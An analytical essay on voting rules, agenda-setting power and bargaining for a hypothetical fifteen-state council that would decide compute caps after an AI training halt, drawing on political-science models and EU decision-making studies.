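The side-payment result fails if even one state has a veto. The setter can never take away what that state has, because no proposal can pass without its vote. On a fifteen-state council, raising the threshold from fourteen votes to fifteen therefore matters much more than any earlier increase. With a threshold of fourteen, the setter can take everything within fifteen rounds, but a threshold of fifteen gives every state a veto, so she must leave each one at least as well off as it was at the start.

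The three-dimensional result also fails when one state has a veto. If a package lies on the straight line between the setter's ideal and that state's ideal, any move that brings it closer to one takes it further from the other. The vetoing state would therefore block any change the setter prefers, even if the other fourteen states agreed with her.

Scher and colleagues' draft gives both the United States and China a veto, so its technical body could not lead the Council the way the agenda setter in Ali and colleagues' model leads her voters. The fifteen-member draft is much closer to that model because it gives nobody a veto over the cap. Giving the five permanent members of the UN Security Council a veto would restrain the Director-General, but it would also let any one of them keep the halt in force.

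### Deadlines and endless reconsideration

The setter's power also depends on there being a last round. Daniel Diermeier and Pohan Fong (2011) and Vincent Anesi and Daniel Seidmann (2014) studied what happens if the setter can always make another proposal. In Anesi and Seidmann's version, the process ends only when she proposes to keep the current policy or the voters reject a proposal.

Ali and colleagues apply this rule to their four policies. If w is the current policy, the setter keeps it. If x is current, she proposes w and a majority accepts. If y is current, a majority prefers x and would accept it if only one round were left. With no last round, however, the voters know that x would only lead to w, and a majority prefers y to w, so they reject x and y stays. If z is current, the best the setter can get is y.

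Starting from y, the setter gets x if she can make only one offer, and w if she has two rounds and a deadline. If she can keep making proposals forever, the policy stays at y. She would like to promise to stop at x, but only a deadline would make the voters believe her.

More generally, Ali and colleagues find that extra rounds never hurt the setter as long as their number is finite, while an endless process is never better for her than a single offer. The deadline doesn't have to be known from the start, as long as it becomes known early enough. Three rounds' notice is enough when side payments are possible and the threshold is no more than two thirds. A setter may therefore want to create a deadline, perhaps by declaring a crisis or by attaching her proposal to a decision that can't wait, such as an increase in a government's debt limit.

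Whether an AI council would face a deadline depends on the treaty. Finke's suggested five-year agreement has one, because the parties must settle what follows before it expires, although the proposed two-year extension would make that deadline less pressing. A council that may change a standing cap in any week has no such deadline, but the Director-General could still create some urgency under either 2025 draft by making a thirty-day emergency change.

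Ali and colleagues argue that many open-ended policies consist of separate decisions with separate deadlines. A legislature can choose next year's budget only until next year begins, and it can later choose a different budget for the year after. The argument applies less well to a compute cap. If the council permits a large run in 2030, the resulting model will still exist in 2031, even if the council lowers the cap again. The decisions for different years are therefore not separate, and it is hard to say how much power the setter would keep.

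Drafters who wanted a weaker proposer could let the council reopen any package at any time. Developers would then have trouble planning, since a cap might change in the middle of a training run. Allowing packages to be reopened might also do little to weaken the proposer if governments disagreed along only one dimension. In that case, a permissive proposer can win a cap of almost sixteen steps with a single offer, and no majority will agree to raise it further. Voters therefore have no reason to refuse the first offer for fear of a later increase, even if the council can reconsider the cap endlessly.

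### What the setter needs to know

Romer and Rosenthal's official knows exactly how each voter will vote. The setter and all the voters in Ali and colleagues' model know everyone's preferences. In their four-policy example, voters 1 and 3 accept the first proposal because they correctly predict how the next two votes will go. If they wrongly believed that rejecting it would keep z in force, they would both reject it. The setter would then have two rounds left and could get only x. Both voters like x less than w, so their mistake would hurt them as well as the setter.

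Governments also have a reason to hide what they would accept. In the one-dimensional council, a permissive proposer needs state 8 and offers it almost sixteen steps. If state 8 convinces her that its ideal is only five steps, she will turn to state 7 for the eighth vote and offer a little under fourteen, which state 8 prefers. If several states bluff, she may misjudge them all and lose the vote, and the halt would continue even though every state wanted to end it.

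Ali and colleagues suspect that the result for voters who look only part of the way ahead depends on exactly how far ahead each one looks. They also suggest studying voters who form blocs so that the setter can't play them off against each other, and agendas that a committee controls. Both would matter on a council of governments. If the voters in the four-policy example could bind themselves to vote together, they would keep z.

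Sharing the right to propose may spread power less than it seems to. Ali and colleagues cite a 2006 model by Douglas Bernheim, Antonio Rangel and Luis Rayo in which the right passes from one legislator to another and each proposal can include local projects. The last proposer effectively dictates the outcome. In a 2019 model by Ali, Bernheim and Xiaochen Fan, the first accepted offer ends the bargaining, and the first proposer can take everything if voters have some idea of who will hold power later. If a council rotated its chair every month, governments might therefore fight over when each of them held it.

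Both models still allow only one proposal at a time. Romer and Rosenthal expected groups that wanted smaller budgets to try to break the official's monopoly, and they asked whether competition would return the outcome to the median voter's ideal or leave the official with some of that power. On the fifteen-state council, eight states could replace a cap of almost sixteen steps with a cap of eight steps as soon as any of them could propose an amendment.

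## The view that amendment rules settle the matter

If any state may offer amendments, a permissive proposer can no longer push the one-dimensional council to a cap of almost sixteen steps. But when packages have several terms, a majority can usually find a change it likes, whatever the text, and a council that allowed every change might never finish. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast argued in the 1980s that real legislatures finish because their procedures rule out most of the changes a majority might want, and that vote trading and coalition-building could not explain it. If they are right, whoever writes the amendment rules has a large say in which package replaces the halt.

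### One term at a time

Suppose three blocs of five states each disagree about the cap and the start date. The permissive bloc wants a cap three steps above the halt, starting in 6 months. The cautious bloc wants one step in 18 months, and the patient bloc wants two steps in 30 months. Each state cares as much about one step of cap as about 12 months of delay.

If the council votes on the cap alone, a cap of two steps wins, because ten states oppose anything higher and ten oppose anything lower. For the same reason, 18 months wins a vote on the date. The package combining the two can defeat any amendment that changes only one term. But ten states would support an amendment that lowers the cap by half a step and delays the start by six months. The amended package is 0.7 units from the ideals of both the cautious and the patient bloc, while the original is 1 unit away.

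The original package is therefore safe only if the rules forbid changing both terms at once. Shepsle called this kind of stability a structure-induced equilibrium. The US Congress has similar rules. Each committee handles particular subjects, and in the House an amendment must normally be germane, meaning on the same subject as the text it would change.

The weakness is that the ten states could first vote to suspend the rule, if a majority can change the rules of procedure. Krehbiel's *Sophisticated Committees and Structure-Induced Equilibria in Congress* defends Shepsle's theory as useful for understanding Congress despite its simplifications, some of which it corrects. But members of Congress have worked under a settled committee system for generations, and a new council of governments would have no such habits to protect its rules.

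Shepsle and Weingast, in *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power*, also point out how easily other members can get around a committee. If a committee refuses to release a bill, members can force it out with a discharge petition, and they can amend a bill that the committee has written to suit itself. Shepsle and Weingast argue that committees stay powerful anyway because they have a veto at the end of the process, when committee members negotiate the final text with the other chamber. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted gives the United States and China a comparable final veto, since their inspectors must approve every large training run whatever cap the Council has adopted.

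### First drafts and last amendments

The number of votes an amendment needs can decide whether the first draft or the last amendment matters more. On the invented council, where packages A, B and C form a cycle, suppose an amendment may replace the whole text and needs 8 or 10 votes. C can then replace A, A can replace B, and B can replace C. If the council allows one amendment before the final vote, the outcome depends on the draft and on which bloc may amend it.

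| First draft | States with leading developers amend | Security-first states amend | States without frontier developers amend |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | C | C |
| B | A | B | A |
| C | B | B | C |

The amending bloc gets its favourite package from two of the three drafts, and never gets the one it likes least. A drafter who knows which bloc will amend can offset some of this advantage. For instance, if the states without frontier developers will amend, the states with leading developers want A but should draft B, because the amending bloc would change B to A and A to C.

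If amendments and final adoption both need 11 votes, the cycle ends because no package can replace another. A first draft of B or C survives the amendment stage and then replaces the halt by 15 votes to 0. A first draft of A also survives the amendment stage, but it fails at final adoption because it wins only ten votes against the halt. The higher threshold therefore shifts power from whoever amends last to whoever writes the first draft, as long as that draft is B or C. If amendments needed 11 votes but final adoption needed only ten, the drafter could also get A adopted.

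If states look ahead, those with leading developers would know that a draft of A would fail, so they would accept B or C as an amendment to avoid keeping the halt. All fifteen states would vote for either amendment, and the first bloc to offer one would choose between them.

The voting method can also reverse the effect of the order. Many European parliaments vote yes or no on one complete text at a time and stop at the first that passes. If the council did this with a threshold of 8 or 10 and every state looked ahead, whichever package came first would win. For example, if A came first and the states rejected it, the remaining votes would lead to B, whether B or C came next. Ten states prefer A to B, so they would accept A in the first vote.

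Much agenda theory covers only a series of votes between pairs of options. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* extends the theory to every type of agenda that common parliamentary practice allows, and finds that agendas then have more influence, even when voters look ahead. A treaty that fixed the order of votes but let the chair choose their form would therefore give the chair considerable power.

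### Dividing a fixed sum under closed and open rules

David Baron and John Ferejohn's 1989 model is the standard comparison of closed and open rules. In the model, a group divides a fixed sum by majority vote, and each member cares only about their own share. The group draws a proposer at random, who suggests a division. Under the closed rule, the group votes on the proposal immediately. If it fails, the sum loses some of its value and the group draws a proposer at random again.

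In *Bargaining in Legislatures*, Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002) tested the model with groups of five people dividing $25, which shrank by 20 percent after each round. If the first proposal fails under the closed rule, $20 remains and each member can expect $4 of it on average, so a member should accept $4 now. The proposer needs two other votes, so she should offer two members $4 each, give the other two nothing, and keep $17.

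Under the open rule, the group draws another member, who can either second the proposal, which sends it to a vote, or offer an amendment. If the member offers an amendment, the group votes between it and the original, and the winner becomes the proposal in the next round. Members who get nothing from the proposal will amend it if they have the chance. In the model with five members, the proposer still buys only two supporters and accepts a 50 percent risk of an amendment. The supporters now cost $6 each, because a member who rejects an offer may be able to amend a later one, and this leaves the proposer $13.

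The participants were students from two universities in Pittsburgh. Frechette and colleagues ran four sessions under each rule. Each session had 10 or 15 rounds of bargaining, which they called elections, and each round started from scratch.

| | Closed rule, predicted | Closed rule, observed | Open rule, predicted | Open rule, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer's average share in accepted proposals | $17 | $8.30 | $13 | $6.21 |
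| Elections settled in the first round | 100% | 96.4% | 50% | 74.5% |
| First-round proposals giving two members $2 or less between them, last five elections | 100% | 65.3% | 100% | 4.0% |

The open rule reduced the proposer's share and caused more delay, as the model predicts. But the proposer's advantage was much smaller than predicted under both rules. Members always voted against first-round offers below $4 and almost always accepted $5 or more, which suggests they judged offers against an equal split. Under the open rule, generous proposals also earned proposers more, because those who shut out two members asked for only about $8.50 for themselves, too little to make up for the risk of an amendment.

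A second experiment ran the closed rule for longer, with 25 elections and an extra participant who followed a programmed strategy of asking for more and more. In the last three elections, proposers asked for $12.05 on average, still well short of $17. Members rejected the programmed participant's proposals when these came close to the predicted split.

Governments have expert advisers and far more at stake, so they might exploit a closed rule more thoroughly than students do. But Frechette and colleagues note that parties in coalition governments also divide ministries more evenly than the model implies.

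### How many supporters an open rule requires

Britz and Gersbach (2026), in *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining*, found a gap in Baron and Ferejohn's analysis. Baron and Ferejohn assumed that a member who would amend a proposal would also vote against it. But a member may want to amend a proposal and still vote for it if somebody else seconds it, to avoid further delay. The proposer therefore needs a majority of votes but only a few members willing to second the proposal.

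When delay costs little, Britz and Gersbach's solution has about √n willing seconders in a group of n members, provided that n is at least nine. More exactly, the number k satisfies

k² − k ≤ n ≤ k² + k,

and the average delay is (n − 1 − k)/k rounds. For fifteen states dividing a stock of compute by simple majority, k is 4 and the delay is 2.5 rounds. The proposer takes 29 percent of the compute and offers about 13 percent to each of the four willing seconders. Three more states get 6.7 percent each, enough to make them vote yes. The other seven get nothing. Under the closed rule, the proposer would take 53 percent, seven states would get 6.7 percent each, and seven would again get nothing. So the open rule nearly doubles what four states receive, but does nothing for the seven outside the majority.

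The solution covers only fairly simple strategies that do not depend on how earlier rounds went, and other equilibria may exist. The five-member experiment also cannot test the prediction that distinguishes this solution from Baron and Ferejohn's, because that prediction concerns larger groups.

Delay can also cancel out the gain in fairness. With 51 members and a sum that halves in value each round, Britz and Gersbach calculate an average delay of four rounds under the open rule, and even members other than the proposer can expect slightly less than under the closed rule. They suggest that a large legislature give the task to a small, representative committee that uses the open rule, then hold a closed vote on the result. Without such a committee, a conference of 151 parties would face an average delay of 11.5 rounds by their formula. A treaty could use a fifteen-state council as the committee,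 though permanent seats for five powerful states would make it less representative.

In this model, everyone gets nothing until they agree, so everyone wants to hurry. A government that is fairly content with a halt, however, loses little from delay and could use an open rule to keep amending proposals until the others offered it much more.

### When the choice of rule makes little difference

Amendment rules may matter mainly because they let someone else make a proposal. Under Baron and Ferejohn's open rule, a randomly drawn member can replace the proposer's text. In Ali and colleagues' model, one agenda setter makes every proposal. They find that, for given preferences and a given voting rule, a wide range of procedures leads to the same outcome, and that their main result holds under both open and closed rules. If the Director-General wrote every amendment as well as every first draft,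 an open rule would do little to protect the council's members.

A closed rule doesn't necessarily mean the proposer is powerful, either. Frechette and colleagues cite figures showing that the US House of Representatives applied restrictive rules to 15 percent of bills in 1977–78 and 66 percent in 1991–92. Members normally approve these rules themselves. *Committee proposals and restrictive rules* (Banks 1999) models a legislature that sees a committee's bill before a majority decides whether to allow amendments. When policy has more than one dimension, the majority almost always chooses the closed rule, but the outcome can be extremely close to what an open rule would have produced.

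A likely reason is that the committee must offer a majority something at least as good as what that majority expects from open debate. Members of the fifteen-state council could get the same protection by seeing the package before they vote on whether to allow amendments. A treaty that imposed a closed rule in advance would remove that protection.

### Splitting the package

Voting on the cap, conditions and date separately can produce very bad results when a state's view of one term depends on the others, even though it seems to avoid a take-it-or-leave-it choice. Such dependence is likely here, because a government may accept a high cap only with strict inspection.

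Suppose a council of fifteen states must decide whether to relax each of three safeguards: a low cap, foreign inspectors and a late start. One group of five states insists on the low cap, another on the inspectors, and another on the late start, but each would like to relax the other two. All fifteen would accept any package that keeps at least one safeguard, but would rather keep the halt than drop all three.

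| Proposed change | States that want the low cap | States that want inspectors | States that want a late start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the cap | No | Yes | Yes | Passes 10–5 |
| Drop foreign inspectors | Yes | No | Yes | Passes 10–5 |
| Start early | Yes | Yes | No | Passes 10–5 |

If each state votes for the terms of its favourite package, the council drops all three safeguards and adopts the combination that every state likes least. In a final vote on the whole package, the states would reject it 15 to 0, but the halt would then stay in force even though all of them would have accepted many other packages.

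Lacy and Niou (2000) show in *A Problem with Referendums* that separate majority votes can choose a combination that every voter ranks last, or one that would lose a direct vote to each of the others. They also found a real example of such a paradox in an internet vote. Voting on complete packages would avoid the problem, but even with five options for each of the three terms, there would be 125 packages.

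Lacy and Niou find that announcing the result of each vote before the next one prevents these worst outcomes. Once the fifteen states know they have raised the cap and dropped the inspectors, all of them will vote for a late start. But the last safeguard on the agenda is then the one that survives, so the chair can choose which group gets its favourite package. *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue*, however, finds that when voters look ahead, changing the order of the issues cannot completely prevent such paradoxes.

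A treaty could instead require that every package keep at least one safeguard. The council would relax the first two it voted on, and the rule would then protect the third. Nehring, Pivato and Puppe (2013), in *The Condorcet set*, study such linked questions, where earlier answers can force later ones. In this example, the majority wants to relax all three safeguards but the rule allows only two. Each of the three possible pairs matches the majority's wishes equally well, so only the order of the votes determines which pair is relaxed.

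The states could also trade votes, which Lacy and Niou list as another way to avoid the worst combinations. But *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (Casella and Macé, 2020) finds that vote trading is typically inefficient, so the states might avoid the worst package this way without reaching a good one.

### Amendments meant to sink a package

Opponents of a package sometimes support an amendment because they expect it to make the whole package fail. Suppose the security-first states now prefer the halt to every package. Package A is on the table, and ten votes are enough to amend or adopt it. Without an amendment, it would pass with the votes of the other two blocs.

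The security-first states propose an amendment that would make the states with leading developers give half of their chips to the states without frontier developers. It passes with ten votes, from the security-first states and the states that would receive the chips. But the states with leading developers now prefer the halt to the amended package, so they and the security-first states vote against the package, and it fails by 10 votes to 5.

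The tactic works only if the states without frontier developers don't foresee the outcome or can't act on it. If they do foresee it, they should vote against the free chips to save A. But some of their governments might find that hard to explain at home, especially if the council publishes how each state voted.

Requiring 11 votes for an amendment would stop this one, but it would also make a bad first draft harder to fix. States could instead vote on the original text whenever an amended version fails. The security-first states would then gain nothing from the amendment, because A would still pass afterwards. But supporters of an original text could vote down a reasonable compromise in the hope of getting everything they wanted.

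### Sharing the right to propose

Rival proposals are the most direct remedy for a sole proposer's power. Suppose two proposers each submit a sealed cap in the one-dimensional example, where the fifteen states' ideal caps run from one to fifteen steps. The council chooses between the two caps, then votes on whether to adopt the winner or keep the halt. The cap closer to eight steps wins the first vote, so even a very permissive and a very cautious proposer have reason to move towards the middle. When proposals contain several terms, the cycle can return under the same design. If the three blocs submitted A, B and C, the chair could choose the winner by choosing the order of the votes.

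Drawing a proposer by lot prevents any one official from controlling every draft, but it does not guarantee a moderate result. If the council in the one-dimensional example drew one state and let it make a single offer under simple majority, that state could get its own ideal cap, anywhere from one to fifteen steps. Rotation would be more predictable, which would help governments plan but also let them delay a vote until a friendly state held the chair. Changing proposers may not spread power for long. Ali and colleagues cite a 2004 model by Anastassios Kalandrakis in which the result is still dictatorial even though members take turns dividing a sum, with each decision staying in force until the next.

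A right of petition would let a minority, perhaps five states, force a vote on a text of its own. It is the best answer to gatekeeping. Under the draft treaty, a Director-General who refused to propose B could keep the halt in force even though all fifteen states on the invented council prefer B. A petition would let any bloc bring B to a vote. But the blocs could also keep petitioning to replace whichever package had just passed, and at a threshold of ten votes they would keep succeeding. Requiring six signatures would hardly help, because the supporters of A could easily find a sixth state that preferred A to B. A one-year wait before anyone could reopen a package would do more, though it would also delay the correction of a dangerous mistake.

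The council could also allow only amendments that tighten a package, much as parties to the wildlife trade treaty may narrow a proposal but not widen it. This rule would constrain permissive drafters but not cautious ones. In the one-dimensional example, a majority could cut a draft of fifteen steps to eight, but nobody could raise a draft of three, even though twelve states want a higher cap.

It would also break the invented council's cycle, provided that C's shared access to compute does not count as loosening. C could still displace A, but B could no longer displace C, nor could A displace B. Governments that trust the drafter less than they trust one another might consider this a good trade-off. But tightening also makes it easy to defeat a package. Cautious governments may sincerely want inspectors to have full access to a developer's code, and governments that oppose any resumption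 can vote with them, knowing the states with leading developers will reject the whole text as a result.

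## The view that bargaining outside the vote settles the matter

States with leading developers can vote against a package they dislike, but they can also leave the treaty or stay in it and break the rules. Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 to resume commercial whaling. If the United States ignored the halt, the halt would no longer cover most of the world's AI computing capacity, and every other government would know this before anyone submitted a proposal. On this view, governments bargain based on what each state could get without an agreement, then use the vote to record the result.

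### What leaving is worth

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed what is now a standard way to predict such a bargain. Each side's gain from an agreement is how much better off it would be than if the talks failed. The predicted agreement is the one that maximizes the product of these gains.

Suppose an agreement on resuming training is worth 100 units to two groups of states, those with laboratories and those without. If the talks fail, the first group trains anyway and gets 50, while the second gets 10. An agreement therefore creates 40 extra units, which the two groups split equally, so the first ends up with 70 and the second with 30. If the first group could get 70 without an agreement, only 20 extra units would be left to split, and the first would end up with 80 and the second with 20. The calculation doesn't depend on who has the right to propose or amend.

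A threat to leave works only if the others believe it. Suppose the states with leading developers on the invented council would rather leave than accept package C or the halt, but would stay under A or B. Adopting C or keeping the halt would then end the treaty. That leaves A and B, and A beats B by ten votes to five, so the cycle disappears without any change in the rules. If these states would put up with C, their threat is a bluff and the cycle returns. Other governments can also make leaving less attractive, for example by closing their markets to the departing state's AI companies.

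Side deals can also break the cycle. The states with leading developers could privately promise to give compute to the states without frontier developers if A passes. If the promise is generous enough and the leaders give up little to keep it, both blocs will rank A first, and A will beat every other option by ten votes to five in any order of voting. The security-first states could make a rival offer in return for votes for B. But someone would still need to be allowed to propose A, and A would fail under an eleven-vote threshold unless the deal also won over a security-first state.

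### Equal votes in trade negotiations

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO), make decisions by consensus, so any member can formally block one. *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (Steinberg, 2002) explains why the results have nevertheless favoured the strongest members. When states bargain using only their rights under the rules, the agreement leaves nobody worse off and the gains are roughly equal. When they also use power from outside the rules, the gains are unequal and some states may lose. Steinberg finds that members have opened rounds of trade talks by bargaining within the rules and closed them by also using outside power. The closing stage matters more because it produces the binding obligations.

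For example, at the end of the Uruguay Round (1986–1994), the United States and the European Community left the old GATT and joined the WTO, which had much broader obligations. A developing country could refuse to join, but it could not keep the old agreement with its two largest markets, so its power to block changes to the GATT was of little use.

The security-first states can block package A under the fifteen-member draft treaty, but the states with leading developers could get around this in a similar way, by leaving together and opening a new treaty that contained A. The security-first states would then have to choose between joining it and having no agreement with the states that do most of the training.

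Steinberg argues that powerful states keep the consensus rule partly because they can learn from weaker states' objections what those states will accept before settling the agenda. He calls this "organized hypocrisy" because the rule treats states as formally equal while the United States and the European Community dominate the agenda.

His account is strong evidence that equal votes do not produce equal influence, but much weaker evidence that agenda setting is unimportant, because their power also let these two members control the agenda. States also have different incentives to leave a trade agreement than to leave a halt. A large economy that leaves a trade agreement can deny others its market while protecting its own producers, but a government that resumes dangerous training may endanger its own population as well as others.

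### Testing the view on European Union decisions

The European Union has detailed rules on who may propose, amend and block a law, and its governments also bargain constantly. Thomson, Stokman and colleagues could therefore test models of formal procedure and models of bargaining on the same decisions in *The European Union Decides* (2006). Christopher Achen's chapter, *Evaluating political decision-making models*, compares the models' forecasts.

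The researchers interviewed experts on the negotiations, many of whom had taken part for governments, the European Commission or the European Parliament. The experts identified the most disputed issues in each proposed law and defined the two ends of each dispute as 0 and 100. They placed every government, the Commission, the Parliament and the final decision on that scale, along with the status quo if there was one. They also estimated salience, meaning how much each participant cared about the issue. The first dataset covered 66 proposals, many with several disputed issues, and a later version covered 125.

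The bargaining model that did especially well is known as the compromise model. It predicts an average of the participants' positions, weighted by their power and by salience:

sum of (power × salience × position) ÷ sum of (power × salience).

Suppose the invented council's three blocs have positions of 100, 20 and 60 on the compute cap, with salience scores of 80, 100 and 20. If they are equally powerful, the predicted outcome is 56. If the first bloc has three times the power of each of the others, the prediction rises to about 76. Letting another bloc write the first draft would not change either figure.

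In *Bargaining Power in the European Union*, Schneider, Finke and Bailer (2010) compared several versions of Nash's model on the 66 proposals. A version that took account of salience predicted best. Versions based on the governments' power resources were less accurate on average, though some of their predictions were quite precise. Pressure from national parliaments, which some theorists expect to strengthen a government's bargaining position, made little difference. These results support the idea that bargaining decides outcomes, but not that the most powerful state usually wins. Luxembourg, for instance, largely blocked plans to harmonise taxes on capital but could not prevent closer coordination of indirect taxes.

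Models of formal procedure predicted less accurately than the compromise model. Slapin (2014), in *Measurement, model testing, and legislative influence in the European Union*, argues that imprecise data could produce this result even if procedure decided every outcome. Suppose the status quo is 0, one side's ideal is 30 and the other's is 80. If the second side can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, the outcome is 60. Nash's model, with Slapin's loss function, predicts about 38. If the experts mistakenly record the first side's ideal as 38, the single-offer prediction rises by 16 points, to 76, while Nash's rises by 9, to 47.

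Slapin simulated 150 issues in which one side always made a take-it-or-leave-it offer. He added random errors to the recorded positions and outcomes, then checked which model seemed to explain the outcomes better. He repeated this 1,000 times for each size of error.

| Typical error in each recorded position, on the 100-point scale | Simulations in which the true model came out ahead |
|---|---|
| 2 points | All |
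| 4 points | 77% |
| 8 points | Under 2% |

With errors of 8 points, the true model's predictions were off by about 14 points on average and those of Nash's model by about 9. Slapin thinks the real data are probably at least this imprecise.

Leinaweaver and Thomson (2014), in *Testing models of legislative decision-making with measurement error*, reply that Slapin's result depends on an unrealistic assumption about how the participants' positions are spread. In his simulations, one side's ideal positions are spread evenly between 0 and 60 and the other's between 40 and 100. Leinaweaver and Thomson simulated distributions closer to those in the European data and found that, if procedure had decided the outcomes, the procedural model would have predicted best even with large measurement errors. Their reply makes measurement error a much less likely explanation for the compromise model's success,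 though they also argue against discarding procedural models.

An accurate prediction doesn't prove that bargaining happened the way a model describes. Arregui, Stokman and Thomson (2004), in *Bargaining in the European Union*, note that researchers had tested models of bilateral deals and threats only against final outcomes, even though these models are about how individual governments change their positions. *Decision-Making Models, Rigor and New Puzzles* (2004) also questions whether the data matched each theory equally well, and whether the models should treat an issue as a single contest or as part of a repeated one. European governments meet repeatedly, so one that gives way today can expect something in return later. A government that gives way in a vote to end a training halt might have less chance of getting something back.

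The procedural models may also have failed because they had the wrong number of dimensions. Junge and Koenig (2007) describe earlier tests in which switching between one and two dimensions changed the predictions, while switching between rival interpretations of the same procedure had little effect. Those tests compared different readings of one set of rules, so they provide little evidence about what would happen if the rules themselves changed.

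### Bargaining in the shadow of the vote

Governments that settle a package in private still know what would happen if they failed to agree. Take the fifteen states whose ideal caps run from one to fifteen steps above the halt. If eight votes are enough, state 1 knows that the others can adopt a cap of eight steps without it, so it might accept that cap in return for stricter inspections. The decision would then be unanimous. If all fifteen votes were necessary, state 1 could refuse any cap above two steps. A council's decisions may therefore depend on the voting threshold even if it never takes a contested vote.

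The European tests also begin late in the process, because the experts identified disputes within proposals the Commission had already made. In most areas, only the Commission can propose laws. An average of governments' positions might predict how they settled those disputes, but not which proposals the Commission never made. A Director-General who kept package B off the agenda would likewise leave no decision to code.

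Whoever drafts the negotiating text can have influence even where every state may make proposals. Tallberg (2006), in *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations*, explains why governments accept this. When there are many parties and rival drafts, talks can stall before anyone finds a text worth debating. Governments also hide what they would accept, so they may miss an agreement they all want. They therefore tell the chair their limits in private and let the chair write a single text to replace the rival drafts. A chair can also decide when to meet and who speaks. According to United Nations guidance, *The Chair's Activities in Guiding the Work of a Committee*, a committee can't conduct any formal activity unless its chair or a vice-chair presides.

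This gives the chair much of the knowledge that the agenda setter in Ali and colleagues' model needs. If several texts are acceptable to enough states, the chair can offer the one he or she prefers. Tallberg expects chairs to have more room to do this under majority voting than under unanimity, because they don't need every party's support.

The way a council chooses its chair affects how much latitude the chair gets. When the office rotates, Tallberg expects governments to tolerate some favouritism, since each will get a turn. When they elect a chair from among themselves, they are more likely to choose a state with moderate or weak views and to supervise it closely. An international official usually favours the organisation's aims, which under a halt could mean tight limits on training. The Director-General in the fifteen-member draft would be such an official.

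Tallberg's evidence comes mainly from the EU Presidency, which rotates among member governments every six months. *The Power of the Presidency* (2004) examines how Germany handled talks on the Agenda 2000 reforms and how France handled treaty negotiations in 2000. Tallberg concludes that the office helped governments reach agreement and also let the government holding it influence who gained. His 2006 book on EU negotiations finds the same pattern more widely.

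Chairs may be less selfish than this theory assumes, because governments expect them to be neutral and may stop cooperating with one they distrust. *Why Do Only Some Chairs Act as Successful Mediators?* (Walker and Biedenkopf, 2020) compares the failed climate talks in Copenhagen in 2009 with those that produced the Paris Agreement in 2015. It finds that negotiators let a chair mediate when they believe the chair is competent and acts in everyone's interest. Disputes that governments care about intensely should leave a chair even less freedom, but the evidence is mixed. Spyros Blavoukos describes four highly polarised UN negotiations in which chairs sought more autonomy, and in two of the four they succeeded.

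### Separating rules from power

Power and formal rights often belong to the same states, which makes their effects hard to separate. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, for example, the United States and China have both vetoes and most of the world's AI compute. The likely result is a package that suits those two governments, whether power or formal rights decide it.

The best evidence would come from a case in which the right to propose passed to a new proposer while the balance of power stayed the same. The package should then move towards the new proposer's ideal if the proposer decides the outcome, and stay the same if bargaining outside the vote decides it. The opposite test would be a case in which power shifted while the rules stayed the same, perhaps because a state that had depended on foreign chips began to make its own.

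Slapin comes close to the first test by comparing two EU procedures. Under consultation, the Parliament gives the governments an opinion that they may ignore, while under co-decision it can block a law. The governments' relative power is the same under both, but he finds that the Parliament has significantly more influence under co-decision, while the Commission's influence hardly changes. He still estimates that the Parliament has only a third of the governments' collective influence, but he thinks this is too low because of how the positions are measured. The governments' collective position is an average of many recorded positions, so some of the errors cancel out, whereas the Parliament's is a single figure. When he simulated a council and a parliament with equal power, this difference made the council look stronger 92 percent of the time.

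The comparison is good evidence that formal rights matter, but it concerns a veto, not the right to propose. The two procedures also apply to different policy areas, and the Parliament might have had more influence in some of them under either procedure.

The rotating Presidency offers a closer match, since a government's power barely changes on the day it takes the chair. But Germany and France were already among the strongest members, so it is hard to separate the effect of the office from the effect of their own power in Tallberg's two cases. A study of many small states would be more informative. It could check, for example, whether decisions were closer to Luxembourg's position when Luxembourg was in the chair than on similar issues when it was not.

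## Changing the proposer compared with changing the threshold

The European Union's rules changed along with much else, so it is hard to tell how much a new proposer or a new threshold would matter by itself. With an invented council, we can change only the proposer, then only the threshold, and measure how far the outcome moves each time.

### One cap and two secretariats

Suppose the halt bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and the council votes only on a new cap. The fifteen states want caps 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and so on up to 3.0 powers of ten above the halt, so the most cautious state wants about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP and the most permissive wants 10^27. A non-voting secretariat makes a single offer under a closed rule, and the halt stays in force if the offer fails.

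In Romer and Rosenthal's single-offer model, the highest cap that can pass with q votes is twice the ideal of state 16 − q, counting from the most cautious. (Here, a state that is indifferent votes yes.) With these ideals, the limit is

0.4 × (16 − q).

The secretariat gets its own ideal or this limit, whichever is lower. The table gives the results for a secretariat that wants a cap of 3.0 and for one that wants 0.6. All caps are in powers of ten above the halt.

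| Votes required out of 15 | Highest cap that can pass | Result if the secretariat wants 3.0 | Result if the secretariat wants 0.6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 12 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 15 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

With a threshold of eight votes, replacing the permissive secretariat with the cautious one lowers the cap from 10^27 FLOP to about 4 × 10^24, a factor of 250. With a threshold of ten the factor is about 63, and with twelve it is ten. If all fifteen states must agree, the replacement makes no difference to the cap.

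The effect of the threshold depends on which secretariat is in office. Under the permissive secretariat, raising the threshold from eight votes to ten cuts the cap to a quarter, and raising it to fifteen cuts the cap by a factor of 400. Under the cautious secretariat, the threshold has no effect until it reaches fifteen, when the cap falls by a little over a third. A higher threshold restrains a proposer who wants to move further from the halt than the voters do, but it can't help voters who want to move further than the proposer does.

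These two secretariats want very different caps, which makes the choice of proposer look especially important. If one wanted 2.0 and the other 1.4, replacing the first with the second would lower the cap by 0.6 at eight or ten votes and by 0.2 at twelve. Raising the threshold from eight votes to twelve would lower the first secretariat's cap by 0.4, so the two changes would have effects of similar size. The choice of proposer can still matter under unanimity, because a secretariat that wanted a cap of only 0.2 would get it at every threshold, including fifteen.

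### Three packages and the halt

The result is different with the three blocs. In a single closed-rule vote between a package and the halt, package A passes at thresholds up to ten, while B and C pass even at fifteen. The table shows which package each kind of proposer would get.

| Whose ranking the proposer shares | 8 to 10 votes required | 11 to 15 votes required |
|---|---|---|
| States with leading developers | A | B |
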